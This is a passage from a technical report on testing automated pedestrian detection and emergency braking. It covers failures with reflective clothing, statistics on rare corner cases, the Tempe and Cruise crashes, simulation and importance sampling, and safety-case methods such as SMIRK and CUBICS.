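The American tests only partly support the idea that low reflectors are the cause. The CX-5's results fit, since it slowed by more than half for the reflective jacket but never slowed for reflective strips on the limbs. But the CR-V did not slow even for the jacket, which the dummy wore with plain black trousers. In AAA's night tests, the Camry and the Model 3 avoided a dummy in reflective trousers every time, and the Malibu did better than it did with a dummy in ordinary clothes. If low reflectors are the cause, they affect only some systems.

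ADAC's comparisons also changed several things at once. Workwear has more reflective material than a vest, and the child in reflective clothing also carried a school bag. A more direct test would move the strips from the ankles to the chest while keeping the outfit and the amount of reflective material the same.

Kidd and Spivey similarly suggest that the system may treat strips on black clothing as separate segments rather than a whole person. They leave open whether the hardware or the software is at fault. ADAC expects that manufacturers could fix many of the cars with a software update. The Mercedes recognised a child in reflective clothing, but cars with different sensors may need more than new software.

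### What Euro NCAP and the law required

At the time of ADAC's study, neither European law nor Euro NCAP, which awards new cars safety stars, required cars to brake for pedestrians in reflective clothing. Euro NCAP does test automatic emergency braking for pedestrians at night, and ADAC based its procedure on those tests. Auto.cz reports that Euro NCAP considerably expanded the range of situations it tests in 2026 but still does not vary the pedestrian's clothes.

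A new car could meet the EU's requirements for emergency braking and still not brake for a road worker at night. Emergency braking has been compulsory in all new cars in the EU since 2024, according to Blick's *Notbremsassistenten versagen bei Warnkleidung*. Since July 2026, every newly registered car has needed a system that also detects pedestrians. According to ADAC's *Information zu neuen Fahrzeugsystemen zur Erhöhung der Verkehrssicherheit*, the system must recognise a dangerous situation by itself and be able to brake to prevent a collision or make it less severe. It must be on whenever someone starts the car, and the driver must need a sequence of actions to switch it off.

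IIHS and AAA both want test organisations to add different clothing to their protocols. This would give manufacturers a reason to fix the weakness, but only for the outfits in the new protocol. ADAC tested driver assistance in bad weather in 2026 and found that the systems can reach their limits in thick fog and heavy rain. The height of a reflective strip is easier to overlook than weather when listing driving conditions.

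### Whole-car tests compared with image tests

A track test measures whether the car hits the pedestrian and how fast. It covers the headlights, the camera, the tracker, any other sensors and the decision to brake. In AAA's five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3 warned the driver every time, at least 23 m before the dummy, but never applied its brakes automatically. In three runs, it avoided the dummy only because the driver took a foot off the accelerator after the warning and the electric motor slowed the car. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. A test on images would probably have counted the dummy as detected in all five runs.

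Track tests also show that reacting late can lead to a collision. By day, the Malibu warned the driver 17 to 20 m before the dummy in ordinary clothes and always stopped. At night, it warned at 9 to 15 m in four runs and hit the dummy in three of them, at speeds between 11 and 35 km/h. It gave no warning in the fifth run and hit the dummy at full speed. A detector that finds pedestrians only at close range can still have a low miss rate on single images if most of the pedestrians in the test set are close.

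But a collision on the track does not show which part of the system failed. Engineers with access to the car's camera images could check whether the detector drew no box around the dummy, scored the box too low or labelled the dummy as something else. They could then edit the reflective strips out of the same images and run the detector again, which takes far less time than another night on the track.

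Track tests also include too few runs. Five runs without a collision rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 45%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 collision-free runs for each outfit and lighting level. All of these runs would use the same dummy, whereas a large image dataset shows many thousands of different people.

Some of those people may wear reflective clothing, but engineers can compute a separate miss rate for them only if the labels record the clothing. The test set also needs images in which headlights shine directly on the reflective material, since the Accord had no trouble with the same clothes by day. Recordings from track tests could supply such images, but a detector that learns to recognise one dummy in one outfit may still miss a road worker.

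## Rare cases that the test set does not contain

ADAC and the American testers found the weakness with reflective clothing because they thought to dress a dummy in it. Other dangerous cases are missing from every test because they are too rare to turn up in a sample or because nobody has thought of them. Engineers call these corner cases, meaning unusual situations or rare combinations of ordinary conditions that a detector may handle wrongly.

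### Kinds of corner case

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, sort corner cases into five levels, from the easiest for software to recognise to the hardest. The examples below are based on theirs, with a pedestrian added to the first two:

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the pixels | A leaf on the windscreen covers a person |
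| Domain | The general appearance of the surroundings | A detector trained in cities meets someone walking along a country road |
| Object | A single object | A person with a wheeled walking frame and a person on crutches cross at a traffic light |
| Scene | The number or position of familiar objects | A demonstration fills the street |
| Scenario | The course of events over several images | A person whom a construction trailer had completely hidden steps into the road |

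At the scenario level, Breitenstein and colleagues also ask whether the situation is dangerous and whether the training data contained it. Overtaking a cyclist is risky, but the training data contains examples of it. The person behind the trailer is an "anomalous" scenario because it is both dangerous and absent from the training data.

In 2021, Florian Heidecker and colleagues extended this scheme to radar and lidar and grouped the levels into layers. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021), the sensor layer covers faults such as dead pixels, the content layer covers the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer covers scenarios. A separate method layer covers cases that a particular network gets wrong because its training data was incomplete. For cameras, *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) gives people pictured on a billboard as a scene-level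 example and a person breaking a traffic rule as a scenario-level example.

These lists reflect what people find unusual, which may not match what is unusual for a network. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, point out that the older scheme treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated driving systems on sale work only in traffic jams. They propose a definition based on the data instead. Let x be a sensor reading, such as an image, and y its correct label. The pair is a corner case if it has almost no probability under the distribution of the collected data D:

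P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise familiar image. The woman with the low umbrella would be one if the data contained nobody like her. In a co-variate corner case, the objects are familiar but the whole image looks different, for example because of fog. By this definition, a case stops being a corner case once engineers add examples of it to the data.

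A good test score is weak evidence that a pedestrian detector can handle rare cases. Training, validation and test images usually come from one collection, so a case missing from it is missing from all three sets. The network doesn't learn the case, and that gap doesn't lower its test score.

Applying the definition is harder. Taken literally, it makes almost every new photograph a corner case, because no two photographs match pixel for pixel, so engineers need another model to decide which images count as similar. The definition also describes the data rather than the detector's errors. A detector may find a person in an unfamiliar costume easily and still miss many children, even though children appear in its training images. A person who steps out from behind a parked car may look ordinary once visible. Schmidt and colleagues treat such cases separately, because the car needs to slow down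 before anyone is visible.

### How many rare cases a random test contains

Suppose that a certain case occurs in one of every 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. A test of 100,000 random, independent encounters contains one example on average, but the chance that it contains none is:

(1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

By the rule of three, it takes about 300,000 encounters to reduce that chance to 5%.

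The problem grows when there are many types of rare case. Suppose there are 1,000 types, and each occurs once in a million encounters. Together they make up one encounter in 1,000. The chance that a test of 100,000 encounters contains a given type is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or 9.5%, so the test will contain about 95 types. The other 905 account for about 90% of the rare encounters expected in use.

| Random encounters in the test | Types in the test | Share of the rare cases' probability in unseen types |
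|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95 | 90% |
| 1 million | 632 | 37% |
| 3 million | 950 | 5% |
| 10 million | all 1,000, or nearly | less than 0.01% |

Some real cases are rarer than others. If another 100,000 types each occurred once in 100 million encounters, together they would also make up one encounter in 1,000, and a test of 10 million encounters would still miss about 90% of those types.

A random test can still measure the total failure rate without containing every type of rare case. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in all 1,000 types of rare case and in no other encounter. The test of 100,000 encounters will contain about 100 rare cases, so the measured miss rate will be about 0.1%, which matches the true rate.

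The score becomes misleading when engineers use the test to repair the detector. They study the 100 misses, collect training images for the 95 types that caused them and retrain the network until it handles all of those types. The miss rate on the same test is now zero, but on the road it has fallen only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, because the detector still misses the people in the other 905 types. In a new test of the same size, it would miss about 90 people, nearly all in cases the engineers had never seen.

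### Estimating the share of unseen types

The engineers in this example do not know that there are 1,000 types, but they can still estimate how much probability lies in the types they have not seen. The method is named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in a sample of n encounters, the Good-Turing estimate is:

probability that the next encounter is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

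This works because each encounter in the sample can be treated as a new one and compared with the rest. Its type is missing from the rest if it occurs only once in the whole sample. The share of encounters whose type occurs only once therefore estimates how often one more encounter will be of a type not yet in the sample.

In the example, about 90 of the 95 types occur once and about five occur twice or more. The estimate is 90/100,000, or 0.09%, which matches the true probability of the unseen types. Ordinary encounters don't affect N₁, because their types occur many times.

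A real dataset makes the calculation harder. If a video shows the same man on crutches in 50 frames, counting frames would record his type 50 times instead of once and make the estimate too low, so engineers have to count encounters. They also have to decide which encounters belong to the same type. If they treated red and blue umbrellas as different types, more types would occur only once and the estimate would be larger. The sample must also be random. Even then, the result only estimates how often unseen types occur in total. It does not show what they are, whether the detector would fail on them or how much harm a failure would cause.

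### The curse of rarity

More driving produces more rare cases, but very slowly. If one encounter in a million is critical, ten million more encounters add about ten critical ones. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also makes it harder for a network to learn from the few examples it has.

During training, each example contributes a number Xᵢ to the estimate of how a given weight should change. The estimate is the average of these contributions:

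estimated change = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n

Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary and critical ones. They assume that the ordinary contributions cancel out on average, because these examples have nothing more to teach about safety. Individual ordinary contributions still vary, and this variation adds noise. Setting them all to zero would leave the average the same and reduce the noise. If critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, and contributions are typically of similar size in both groups, then:

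variance with all contributions ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical contributions only

If only one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. The useful signal is also small, so training can easily adjust the weights in the wrong direction.

The factor of a million is probably too high for a pedestrian detector, because the two assumptions rarely hold at the same time. Early in training, ordinary and critical contributions may be of similar size, but the ordinary ones do not cancel out because the network is still learning from them. Later, the network detects ordinary pedestrians confidently, and their contributions shrink. Learning to recognise ordinary pedestrians probably also helps with unusual ones. Liu and Feng suggest building systems that can work out how to handle rare events from normal ones, as people do when they learn to drive in less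 than 100 hours.

They also suggest training only on critical examples, but engineers first have to identify these. Besides crashes, the network needs near misses in which the car reacted correctly. Liu and Feng note that most image recognition research on unbalanced data deals with ratios of about 100 to 1, whereas the ratio for critical driving situations may be a million to 1.

### Tempe, 2018

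Two crashes show how much of the danger in a rare case comes from missed detections and how much from the rest of the system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, who was walking a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software did. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

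| Seconds before impact | The software classified the woman as | It predicted that she would |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | a vehicle | (no prediction) |
| 5.2 | an unknown object | stay still |
| 4.2 | a vehicle | stay still |
| 3.9 | a vehicle | move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | a vehicle and an unknown object in turn | move along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | a bicycle | stay still |
| 2.5 | a bicycle | move along the next lane |
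| 1.5 | an unknown object | stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | a bicycle | be in the car's path |

The sensors detected her early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, so a benchmark for pedestrian detectors would have counted her as missed throughout. The wrong label was dangerous because each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. According to the NTSB, the design also did not account for people who cross the road outside a crosswalk.

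The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 m from the point of collision, travelling at 72 km/h. It could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding the software's limits on how hard and how abruptly to brake.

When the software finally recognised the danger, it held back the brakes for a second. Uber had deliberately added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, and relied on the human operator to react. After that second, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that situation, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking system. The operator had been looking down towards a phone, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the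 road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber had changed several parts of the system, so this result does not show how much a better classifier alone would have helped.

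### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped briefly, and then dragged her about 6 m. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

The Cruise car's detector worked well at first. It detected the woman 38 seconds before the car hit her, classified her correctly, and tracked her as she crossed in front of the car and stopped in the next lane. It would have scored excellently on a test using images from those seconds. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would obstruct the Cruise car.

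After the Nissan hit the woman, the software repeatedly lost track of her. It last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the second impact. The car then braked because it had detected something in the road ahead, but it had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her at 30 km/h.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that it could have. Both rely on the same calculation that the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. A system with any reaction time would have braked too late if it had waited until she landed. Koopman's case is stronger for the preceding seconds, when the car could have slowed first because a pedestrian was trapped in traffic beside it, and then because the Nissan had hit her.

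The dragging had other causes. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used to locate the collision detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it. The software moves the car to the edge of the road after a side impact and makes an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognising this. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

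The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of the left wide-angle camera from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. An ordinary test set would be unlikely to reveal this perception failure. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, for instance, would leave out a person mostly under a car.

Even so, Exponent's analysis for Cruise found that the intermittent classification did not contribute to the car moving, because the software treated a collision with anything other than a vehicle as a collision with a pedestrian. The inaccurate position did contribute. Koopman's shorter account, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), suggests that a car wait for a remote operator's approval before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, a precaution that does not require better perception.

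| Part of the system | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors found the woman early, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian | The software lost track of the woman after the first collision and did not track her legs |
| Prediction | The software discarded her past positions and misjudged her path | The software did not consider a collision between the woman and the Nissan |
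| Design | No provision for people crossing away from crossings | A supposed side impact led the car to pull over |
| Response | A one-second delay, then no hard braking | Late braking, then movement with the woman under the car |

More test images of people walking bicycles might have revealed the classification error in Tempe, but no test on individual images could have shown that the software discarded the pedestrian's past positions, or that Cruise's car would move again with a person underneath. More driving might not have revealed these faults either, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before they first injured a pedestrian.

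### Collecting corner cases

One remedy is to collect rare cases on purpose. Breitenstein and colleagues described their examples in almost enough detail for a recording team to stage them. Existing collections include Lost and Found, which contains small hazards on the road, and CODA, which contains unusual objects in real street scenes. Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost and Found to test unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar weather together.

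Such collections can expose a weakness with far fewer images than a random sample would need, but they can contain only cases that someone has imagined or come across.

For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers. They identified seven unmet needs in testing self-driving systems, one of which was a greater diversity of corner cases than existing collections contain. They sent 5,200 emails and received 206 replies, many of them incomplete, so the participants may not be typical of the field.

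Carmakers can also use their customers' cars to find rare cases. Liu and Feng mention Tesla's "shadow mode", which compares what a human driver does with what the software would have done. A disagreement may point to a case worth studying, such as a driver braking for someone the software has missed. However, the comparison does not reveal cases in which both the driver and the software overlook a person.

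### Editing hazards into real scenes

Engineers can also add a rare hazard to a photograph of an ordinary street. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with scenes from nuScenes in *ExceptionDrive*. They defined 21 kinds of hazard, including a hidden pedestrian who enters the car's path. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, chose suitable scenes and wrote the editing instructions. The researchers kept 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes from 17,850 combinations of scene and hazard. They checked 168 of the pairs by hand, and 163 passed.

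Luo and colleagues tested seven planners, programs that choose the car's path. In the edited scenes, every planner chose a path through the hazard or a forbidden area at least 78% of the time, and the worst did so 92% of the time. Because the rest of the scene stays the same, engineers can compare a planner's paths with and without the hazard to see whether it reacted. Some planners changed course noticeably, but in the wrong direction or by too little.

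These percentages are not crash rates, because each planner chose a path from one moment in a recording and could not correct it as the car got closer. The hazards were also deliberately placed where they would conflict with the car. The test does not show whether a planner failed to detect a hazard or detected it and chose a bad path. To test a detector in the same way, engineers could check whether it draws a box around the inserted person, but they would also need to insert ordinary pedestrians with the same editing software. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the detector missed the person because the case was rare or because the editing left traces in the image.

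ExceptionDrive's proportions also don't match how often these cases occur on real roads. Sudden appearances make up about 26% of its pairs. Conflicts over traffic signals and rules make up about 4%, partly because few of the original scenes had suitable traffic lights and junctions.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can generate rare cases as often as engineers like. They can then calculate how often the failures would occur on the road with a method called importance sampling, which uses the same principle as reweighting a test set. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulation. Each simulated encounter gets the weight:

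w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated miss rate is the sum of the weights of all encounters with a miss, divided by the number of encounters.

Suppose that a person is lying on the road in one of every million encounters, and that engineers set the simulator to produce this in one of every ten. The weight is:

w = 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001

In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 1,000 contain a person lying on the road. If the detector misses 300 of them, their contribution to the miss rate is:

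300 × 0.00001 / 10,000 = 0.0000003

That is three misses in ten million encounters. A simulation that followed the frequencies on the road would need about a billion encounters to produce 300 such misses.

The result depends directly on p(x). If people actually lie on the road in one of every 100,000 encounters, the true contribution is ten times as large, and running the simulation for longer will not correct the error. The simulated people must also be as hard to detect as real ones. Weighting cannot account for a case that the simulator leaves out altogether.

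Importance sampling also becomes less reliable as the number of conditions grows, because the weights for each condition multiply. Suppose that engineers raise the probability of each of several independent conditions from 10% to 50%. By a common rule of thumb, which ignores how the misses are distributed, 10,000 encounters with ten such conditions give an estimate about as precise as 71 encounters drawn at road frequencies would. With 20 conditions, the equivalent number falls below one, because a few encounters with very large weights dominate the result. Engineers can greatly reduce this problem by choosing q(x) to match the situations in which the detector fails, but they then need to know roughly what those situations are. Liu and Feng report that most existing methods of this kind can handle only short scenes with few moving road users.

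A random sample of recorded encounters can supply the missing frequencies for cases that engineers already know. If 10 million encounters include 50 people walking a bicycle across the road away from a crossing, the estimated frequency is five in a million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7 to 6.6. The engineers should not search the recordings only with the detector they are testing, because the search would leave out the people it misses. The same sample can also show how incomplete the simulator's list of cases is. If 200 types occur exactly once, the Good-Turing method estimates that about 20 in every million encounters belong to types that are not in the sample.

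## What safety cases add to test results

Carmakers have to decide whether to release a system before it has encountered every rare situation. A safety case justifies that decision with a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test results are part of the evidence, and carmakers use the rest of the safety case to explain how those results relate to the safety of people on the road.

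### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole car. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. The argument explains why the smaller claims together justify the larger one, and the assumptions are the conditions under which this reasoning holds. An invented example shows the parts:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
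| Claim | The car stops for people on pedestrian crossings |
| Argument | It can stop if the detector finds them at least 50 m before the crossing |
| Evidence | The detector found 99% of the people in test images taken from that distance |
| Assumptions | The images represent the crossings in the ODD, and the car approaches at no more than 60 km/h |

The test result supports one small claim near the bottom of the safety case. If cars often approach these crossings at 80 km/h, the 99% result loses most of its value as evidence, even though the detector and the test have not changed.

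In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) point out that evidence can also come from well-documented design processes. They distinguish an error of the network, such as a missed pedestrian, from a failure of the whole driving system, such as unnecessary braking. A safety case has to show how the rest of the system prevents the network's errors from causing system failures.

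### A checklist of safety concerns

In 2020, Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns that such an argument must address when a car relies on a neural network. Abrecht and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the first list, later revised it into 14 concerns and grouped them by source:

| Source | Concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail; the data do not cover all of it; conditions change over time |
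| The data | Training and test data overlap; labels are poor; the data are biased; the data differ from what the car's sensors record |
| The network | Training choices have side effects; confidence scores are unreliable; small changes to an image can change the output greatly; people cannot follow how the network reaches its output |
| The evaluation | The network does not do what its developers intended or specified; metrics ignore safety; behaviour in rare cases is unknown |

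Six of the original concerns stayed the same. The first, that the data may not approximate the real world, became four concerns. The concerns about the side effects of training choices and the mismatch with developers' intentions were new.

Many of these problems do not lower a test score, and overlap between training and test data usually raises it. The list therefore helps engineers look for faults in the evidence itself, but Willers and colleagues left open how to decide whether a safety case addresses a concern well enough.

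### What the standards require

A miss rate covers only part of what ISO 21448 requires. Engineers first analyse which hazards the intended function could cause and which conditions could trigger them. They verify the system against known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones. They add each scenario they find to the known set and may have to change the design to handle it. Before release, they must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and after release they must check their estimate of that risk against experience on the road.

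ISO/PAS 8800 is newer guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to machine learning. ISO 26262 is an older standard on hardware and software faults. ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus from the program code to the data and development tools.

Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 explains how low a detector's miss rate must be, according to Werling and colleagues, who describe the safety framework for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. For such systems, ISO 21448 suggests converting an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into a performance target for each component, but it is vague about the method. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already done this. Werling and colleagues propose deriving the targets from simulations that combine the measured uncertainties of the sensors with those of the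 traffic.

### From a pedestrian crossing to a dataset

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked through such a conversion for a self-driving car on British roads in daylight. They began with a requirement for the whole car, that it stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. From this they derived requirements for the detector:

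- At 50 m from the crossing, it must find the people on the crossing or within a metre of it.
- It must not miss anyone in more than one of five frames, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame.
- It must place each person within 50 cm of their true position.

The 50 m comes from an assumed top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h each second. But at that rate the car would stop in three seconds and about 25 m, not 50 m. It would cover 50 m in that time only if it did not slow down. The longer distance may still be sensible, since it leaves another 1.5 seconds to confirm a detection, and braking half as hard would take the full 50 m. Gauerhof and colleagues give neither reason. A reviewer can find and question this step because the argument is written down, which a miss rate alone would not allow.

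They then derived 14 requirements for the data. For example, if the detector must find people 50 m away, the images must show people at that distance. If it must place them within 50 cm, the labelled boxes must contain the whole body and be at most 10% larger than necessary.

Finally, they compared these requirements with JAAD, a public dataset from North America and Eastern Europe on which they had trained a detector. The dataset failed to meet many of them. Most of its pedestrians were close to the car. It had no British pelican crossings, no fog, no people with disabilities, nobody running and nobody with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket. It also lacked variety in skin colour.

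The detector did worst on people who appeared small in the image, as distant people do. Its log-average miss rate was 29.0% for everyone taller than 50 pixels, 8.0% for unobstructed people 100 to 200 pixels tall and 46.8% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Gauerhof and colleagues could not test the detector against the limit of one miss in five frames, because they lacked the software that would process its output in a car.

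Deriving requirements this way ties the test to a distance at which missing a pedestrian matters, which helps the score measure danger. It also shows which images the dataset lacks before anyone runs a test. Both benefits depend on the assumptions at the top of the argument. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed, to keep their example simple, that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. Uber's test car in Tempe hit a woman who was crossing away from a crosswalk, a case its design had not provided for.

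### SMIRK, a complete published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish their safety cases in full. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a full one for the machine-learning part of SMIRK, a pedestrian automatic emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of documentation, from requirements to test logs.

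The operational design domain (ODD) is restricted to straightforward rural roads on clear days, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. A radar first detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. A YOLOv5 detector then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and a monitor checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. The car brakes only if both checks succeed.

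The monitor is there because unnecessary braking can also kill people. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case and can do very little when the car brakes sharply by itself.

Engineers who had not developed the detector tested it on 208,884 simulated images. The percentages below mostly divide by all images in the distance range, including the few without a pedestrian, which is why the first row is lower than the second would suggest:

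| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. Their written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of the runs, and the 3% limit appears only in the results. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

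All the people in these images are copies of three computer-generated figures: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. None of them appeared in the training images, which makes the test more independent. But the results for "women", "men" and "children" each come from a single figure in many positions, so they are weak evidence of how well the detector finds other people.

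Even so, a weakness is visible in the results by group but not in the average. The monitor raised the number of misses within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were in the male group, which consisted only of the construction worker. The training images contained two men, one in casual clothes and one in business clothes, so the monitor probably rejected the worker as unfamiliar. If he appears in a third of the close images with pedestrians, the complete system missed him about 9% of the time, above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for the child but not for the worker.

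The detector did even worse on people at the edge of the image, missing 16% of them without the monitor and 22% with it. Many of these people had only just come into view from the side, as someone stepping into the road would.

Borg and colleagues also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters, chosen to cover every pair of conditions such as walking speed and starting distance. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a person 20 m away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking hardly slowed the car before impact. Both collisions count as passes because the test required only that the car start braking. Even 25 successes in independent, random encounters would rule out only failure rates above 11%.

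Such tests connect detections with collisions, provided that the simulator is realistic. SMIRK's simulator is weakest on things that are not pedestrians, since a scene contains only what someone puts in it. The detector learned to ignore simple shapes by training on images of cylinders, and the only non-pedestrian objects in the tests were spheres, cones, cubes and pyramids. The tests left out other objects found on real roads, such as signposts, dogs and wheelie bins.

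### What a run-time monitor can catch

A monitor that runs while the car is driving can respond to cases that no test contained. SMIRK's monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on images of pedestrians, it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds a threshold, the monitor rejects the object.

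The monitor correctly rejected all the simple shapes. Within 10 m of the car, however, it could not reliably tell shapes from people, so Borg and colleagues switched it off at that range. They also designed SMIRK to ignore a rejected object for the rest of the encounter, so if the monitor wrongly rejects a person once, SMIRK will miss that person in every later frame.

This monitor cannot find a missed pedestrian, because it examines an image only after the detector has reported one. It can prevent unnecessary braking, but it adds a miss whenever it wrongly rejects a real pedestrian. To catch misses, a monitor would have to check cases where the detector reports no pedestrian, such as when the radar picks up an object that the detector does not recognise. SMIRK ignores unfamiliar objects because an attentive driver can still brake for them, but a driverless car that did the same could run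 over a person in an unusual costume.

Other monitors can detect different problems. In early trials, Borg and colleagues gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, and it showed promise at recognising nightfall or heavy fog, which would take SMIRK outside its ODD. Simple rules can reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian floating in the air.

Monitoring the detector's own confidence seems easier, but networks are often confident when they are wrong. Willers and colleagues cite a proof that a common type of network can become arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data. Such a network consists of many linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, the input stays within one piece, and the difference between the scores for "person" and "background" changes in proportion to the distance t. Suppose the score for "background" leads by 0.5t. The usual formula turns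 this lead into a confidence:

confidence in "background" = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5t))

At t = 2 the confidence is 73%, and at t = 10 it is 99.3%, although the network has learned nothing about either input. Real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data because pixel values have limits, so the proof describes an extreme case. But Sämann and colleagues also report that modern networks tend to be overconfident in general. A monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would miss errors made with high confidence.

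An autoencoder that monitors for unfamiliar images does not depend on the detector's confidence, but it is unlikely to flag familiar figures such as children, whom detectors often miss. Monitors therefore help with cases missing from a dataset only if they flag those cases as unusual.

### Separate estimates for each situation

Engineers can also use data from driving to learn where a detector is unreliable. CUBICS, the method by Herd and colleagues that estimates reliability separately for each situation, starts from counts of people found and missed. With r found and s missed, the estimated chance of finding a person is:

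estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added numbers act like two imaginary observations, one success and one failure. They keep the estimate away from 0% or 100% in a tiny sample and have little effect in a large one. The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as the sample grows.

Herd and colleagues tested a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K images:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
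|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The pooled estimate does not show the problem in fog. But 22 people is a small sample, and they may come from only a few images. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be between about 10% and 44%. The sensible response is to collect more images in fog, or to exclude fog at dawn and dusk from the operational design domain (ODD) until someone has done so.

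The car may not be able to identify its situation with certainty. If it assigns rain a probability of 80%, CUBICS counts a miss as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather. Consistent errors in identifying the situation distort the estimates more. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned some clear-day results to fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic.

The method narrows two gaps because it separates weak situations from the average and can weight each situation by how often it occurs on the road. It assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the list of situations is complete. It also counts every miss equally, whether the person is 5 m or 100 m away, and gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so results from earlier software can make a changed detector look better than it is.

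### Evidence from driving

The most direct evidence of safety is how often cars hurt people, but Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock showed in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that this is hard to measure because of the distance cars must drive. The American traffic death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

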